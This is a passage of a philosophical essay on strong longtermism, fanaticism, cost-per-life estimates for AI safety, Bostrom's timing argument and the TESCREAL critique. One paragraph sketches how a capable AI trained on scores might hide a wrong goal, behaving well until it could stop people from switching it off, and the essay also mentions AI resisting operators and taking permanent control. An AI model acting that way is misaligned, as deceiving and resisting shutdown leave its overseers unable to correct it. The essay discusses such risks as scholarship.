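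10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the discrepancy in the post *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another user confirmed that Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion. Torres repeats Bostrom's result in Current Affairs but changes the 10⁵⁴ years of life to 10⁵⁴ conscious beings, which would make the product 10³². The corrections make the passage more extreme, so they do not weaken Torres's objection. But the calculation is a poor guide to how much anyone should spend if an error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to its recommendation.

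Strong longtermists do not need probabilities anywhere near that small. Belfield thinks that good policies, such as arms control, could reduce existential risk by between 1 and 10 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill more cautiously estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They point out that people sensibly wear a helmet against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. This is a good answer for governments but a weaker one for individuals, because on the same figures a gift of $10,000 would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill grant that few ordinary decisions depend on odds like that, although their thesis is meant to cover individual donors too.

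They also doubt that anyone can reject fanaticism without accepting something else implausible. They cite a paradox from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which starts with a certainty of saving a thousand lives, then reduces the probability by a tenth of one per cent and makes the number of lives vastly bigger. That looks like an improvement, and so does each further step of the same kind. After about 27,600 steps the probability is one in a trillion. If every step was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the original certainty, which is what fanaticism says. To avoid this conclusion, one must hold either that at some step no increase in the number of lives, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability, or that each gamble can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

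The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism outright, partly because people who reject it may have to accept that remote events, even events in ancient Egypt, affect which of two present gambles is better. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* still treats longtermism as a claim about which prospects are better, not about what we ought to do. Torres writes that some longtermists embrace the word "fanaticism". Balwit objects that Torres cites one paper for this and ignores several that treat fanaticism as a serious problem. She is right that longtermists disagree about it, and Greaves and MacAskill conclude only tentatively that fanaticism does not undermine their case.

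Torres's example of destroying Germany comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is generally sympathetic to longtermism. In his scenario, the head of the CIA tells the US president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where this person is. Häggström fears that a president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

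The example has less to do with fanaticism than it seems. Its probability of one in a million is the same as the risk of that bicycle ride. Multiplied by 10¹⁴ future lives, it gives a hundred million expected lives, more than the population of Germany, even without space settlement or digital people. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it gives 8,000 expected lives. The attack looks worthwhile because the president counts possible lives equally with actual ones and recognises no constraint on killing. Belfield's point that the real probabilities are larger does not help here, since a larger probability would make the attack look better.

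Constraints on killing are a better reply, since Greaves and MacAskill allow for absolute or near-absolute ones, which would rule out the attack. Their 2019 draft left less room for this because it relied on the principle that when the stakes are high, constraints tend to become insignificant by comparison and we should do what is best. If that principle were true, the Germans would have little protection, but Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that there are strong grounds for rejecting it. The 2021 version makes an exception for serious constraints, so it is safer but supports fewer conclusions about what we ought to do.

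Balwit also argues that longtermists who are unsure which moral theory is correct should avoid extreme acts that only some theories support, and she notes that Ord and MacAskill wrote a book about taking moral uncertainty seriously. This is a sensible rule of caution, but it depends on how people deal with the uncertainty. If they weigh theories by how much is at stake under each, a theory on which 10²⁴ future lives matter could outweigh all the others even when they think it unlikely to be true.

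Balwit's colleague argues that the president has misapplied an abstract argument, because removing one threat does not necessarily reduce existential risk overall, and a nuclear attack on Germany could easily start a wider war. This is a strong objection, but it would fail if the president could be sure of avoiding such a war. The colleague also distrusts the CIA's one-in-a-million figure because it is a personal guess. Longtermists have to be careful with that objection, since their own figures for AI are educated guesses. They can fairly reply that acting on a bad guess about Germany would kill more than eighty million people, which is far worse than wasting money on a research grant.

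Torres answers that abstract arguments influence what powerful people do, and gives Elon Musk as an example. Peter Singer shares the concern, writing that longtermism can make present problems seem almost insignificant while "providing a rationale for doing almost anything" to help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. Balwit's colleague concedes that policymakers might misread longtermism as a clean, logical justification for extreme acts. This concession makes Torres's fear reasonable, but the danger comes from leaders who trust a calculation and forget the constraints.

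A weak longtermist can avoid most of this trouble. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* points out that strong longtermism makes a clear case for any measure that reduces existential risk on balance, whereas dividing value between the near and long term changes the burden of proof. Someone who reserves some concern for people alive today can support work on pandemics or AI and still refuse to sacrifice a million lives for a 10⁻⁸ reduction in the risk of extinction.

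## Does giving priority to AI risk need longtermism?

Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still fear advanced AI, because it might kill people who are alive today. This argument from living people has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could kill most or all of the people now alive.
2. The probability of this is not tiny.
3. Work done now can lower it.
4. The cost of each life saved compares well with what the same money could do elsewhere.

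Torres's objections to counting possible people do not affect this argument, since it counts only people who already exist. Its weak points are the third and fourth premises.

### The danger to people now alive

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), Scott Alexander urged effective altruists to stop introducing AI safety with questions about our descendants in the year 30,000. He would rather tell anyone under about fifty that unaligned AI, which does not do what people intend, "might kill you and everyone you know". Two months earlier, Neel Nanda had similarly argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that a 1 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within his lifetime is enough to justify working on the problem. He put the chance at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. Nanda works on AI safety full time, but he doubts total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting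 views and does not really identify as a longtermist.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, sketch how such a disaster might happen. Developers train an AI system by scoring its behaviour, and a system can learn to score well while pursuing the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game. When they moved the coin, the model still went to the right-hand end. That mistake was harmless because people could switch the model off or retrain it. A much more capable system might work out that it could not achieve its goal if people switched it off, which would give it a reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop them.

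In 2020 Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. The AI figure is the product of a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it does. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk from AI at more than 10 per cent by 2070. The median answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers was 5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley, writing for the 2025 Oxford volume, stay close to Ord's one in ten but expect the technology decades earlier than he did. The earlier timing matters to the argument from living people because more of today's population would still be alive to face the danger.

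These figures cover more than the chance that everyone dies. It would also be an existential catastrophe if AI permanently took control but left people alive, and the survey question explicitly included permanent disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley still use Ord's 10 per cent as the probability that AI kills at least five billion people, which probably makes the danger to people alive today look somewhat larger than Ord's estimate implies.

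Prominent recent warnings have tended to follow Alexander's advice. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, which introduces the careers charity's video about the book, says the book argues that the current path to superintelligent AI "will kill everyone". A reader can accept that claim without any view about future generations, although Yudkowsky and Soares may well care about them too.

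### How much the money has to achieve

Suppose, purely for illustration, that somebody spends $1 billion on AI safety and that extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive. The cost per life then depends entirely on how far the money lowers the risk:

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
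| 0.000001 percentage points (10⁻⁸) | 80 | $12.5 million |

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2022 that bednets and similar programmes save a life for about $4,500. AI safety saves lives for less money if $1 billion cuts the risk by at least about 0.003 percentage points. The middle row matches Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI safety. By that estimate, a donor who counts only living people should fund bednets, which would save almost three times as many lives for the same money.

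Other estimates are more favourable to work on AI risk. Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, assumed that $3 billion spent over thirty years would cut a 10 per cent risk by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, that would save eight million people alive today at $375 each. He put pandemic prevention at $1,000 a life and animal welfare at the equivalent of $450. But he thought many of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so AI work's twelvefold advantage over bednets gave him no clear reason to put it first.

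A commenter on Lifland's post added that the first billion dollars probably achieves far more than later billions, and guessed that returns might eventually fall to between a tenth and a hundredth of their early level. At a tenth, Lifland's $375 becomes $3,750, barely cheaper than bednets, and at a hundredth it becomes $37,500. So even if the argument justified the first large grants to AI safety, it might not justify the next ones.

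Alexander was less troubled by such comparisons. He estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities, and he thought $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than that. Lifland replied that this was far from obvious, because the same rate would mean $3 billion for a cut of 0.01 percentage points, only three times what one proposed fund hoped to pay. Alexander then said that, to the extent that he was a longtermist, it was because he felt extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. That view shows concern for more than the people now alive, but it falls well short of strong longtermism.

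Governments can justify spending more per life than donors can, because they compare that spending with other ways of protecting their own citizens. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley apply the lowest figure to a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefits by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive in 2025.

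The programme passes the test, but most of the money would go on pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would repay living Americans if it cut the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure whether a research programme has achieved it. The case for the whole programme also depends on a judgement about how much it would reduce the risk. If the reduction were only 0.05 percentage points, the benefits would be worth $323 billion and would not cover a cost of $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely.

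Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument partly because it requires less of governments than longtermism does. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have reason to raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed refuges where a few people could survive to restart civilisation. Refuges would save hardly any of the people now alive, so concern for those people gives little reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay. They also think that consistently applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would.

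### What living people could gain from AI

In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill called any agreement between the two arguments' recommendations fragile. He argued that people who hear how important AI is but don't care about the long-term future may notice how much they could gain from it, decide that the risk is small by comparison, and want to build it as fast as possible.

Bostrom has since worked out a version of that reasoning. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching the system carries a probability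 *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to one in three.

This first model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer, and weighs the added safety against the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. The best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

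A higher average does not make the gamble acceptable. At a 97 per cent risk of immediate death, each person would have a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years of life, or 42 years on average. Most people would surely refuse. The calculation resembles fanaticism, even though the probability is much larger and future people are not counted, so leaving them out does not remove every problem with expected value.

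In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that this perspective is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Torres warns that longtermists will sacrifice living people for the sake of the future. "Astronomical Waste" (Bostrom, 2003) complicates this warning. It shows that someone who counts all future people could favour a very long delay in developing technology if the delay made extinction less likely. Someone who counts only the living has a reason to hurry, because many of them will die during the delay. Longtermists may therefore have more reason to be cautious about the pace of AI than people who count only the living.

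### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres also challenges the AI debate by asking where its ideas came from. In the paper on TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that the movement's prejudices persist among the people building AGI, that these people's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be properly tested for safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. On this account, the people racing to build AGI and many of those who fear it belong to the same utopian tradition.

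Ozy Brennan, who wrote the Asterisk essay, accepts part of this history. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that our descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but would look very similar to a medieval peasant.

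Even if the history is right, it does not show that the fear is mistaken. Whether an AI system would resist its operators depends on how it works and what people do to control it, not on who first asked the question or paid for the research. Origins matter more when the evidence consists of people's judgements. If most estimates of the risk came from one community with a shared faith in superintelligence, their agreement would be weak evidence. The 2022 survey helps a little because it questioned machine learning researchers generally, although Shulman and Thornley note that small changes of wording had changed the answers to an earlier survey by an implausible amount.

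Funding also affects which dangers receive attention. A company could exaggerate a distant catastrophe to distract people from the harm its products already do, and the catastrophe could still be a real possibility. So Gebru and Torres's charge about accountability may be right even if the argument from living people is sound.

Other critics reject the idea of a bundle. A 2023 Medium essay called the bundle a conspiracy framework that tries to connect these movements with eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit a view by grouping it with worse ones. This is a good reply to guilt by association, but it doesn't refute the historical claim, which depends on whether the movements shared people and ideas.

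Torres answered some of this in an FAQ about TESCREAL, denying that everyone who identifies with one of the seven movements is a "TESCREAList" and giving the example of effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, not AGI or longtermism. The clarification is useful, but the example leaves out the cases that matter most to the charge of conflation, which are people like Nanda, who worries about AGI without being much of a longtermist.

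Torres also considers advanced technology dangerous. Asterisk quotes Torres as writing that, at the current rate of development, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. In a 2025 paper on extinction caused by superintelligence, Torres compares three ethical positions. On "equivalence views", how bad extinction is depends only on how it happens. On "further-loss views", the loss of everything that would have come afterwards also makes it bad. On "pro-extinctionist views", it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Someone who holds an equivalence view, which is close to Torres's own position, can still regard an AI killing eight billion people as horrific without counting the loss of people who would never be born.

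Brennan argues that the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is factual, because people who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. But Torres supports a moratorium, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about the danger than Brennan implies. Brennan also asks how a moratorium could work without the threat of force, since Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build AI. Torres should answer that question, but it concerns enforcement and would arise for any strict ban, whether its supporters cared about the next million years or only about people now alive.
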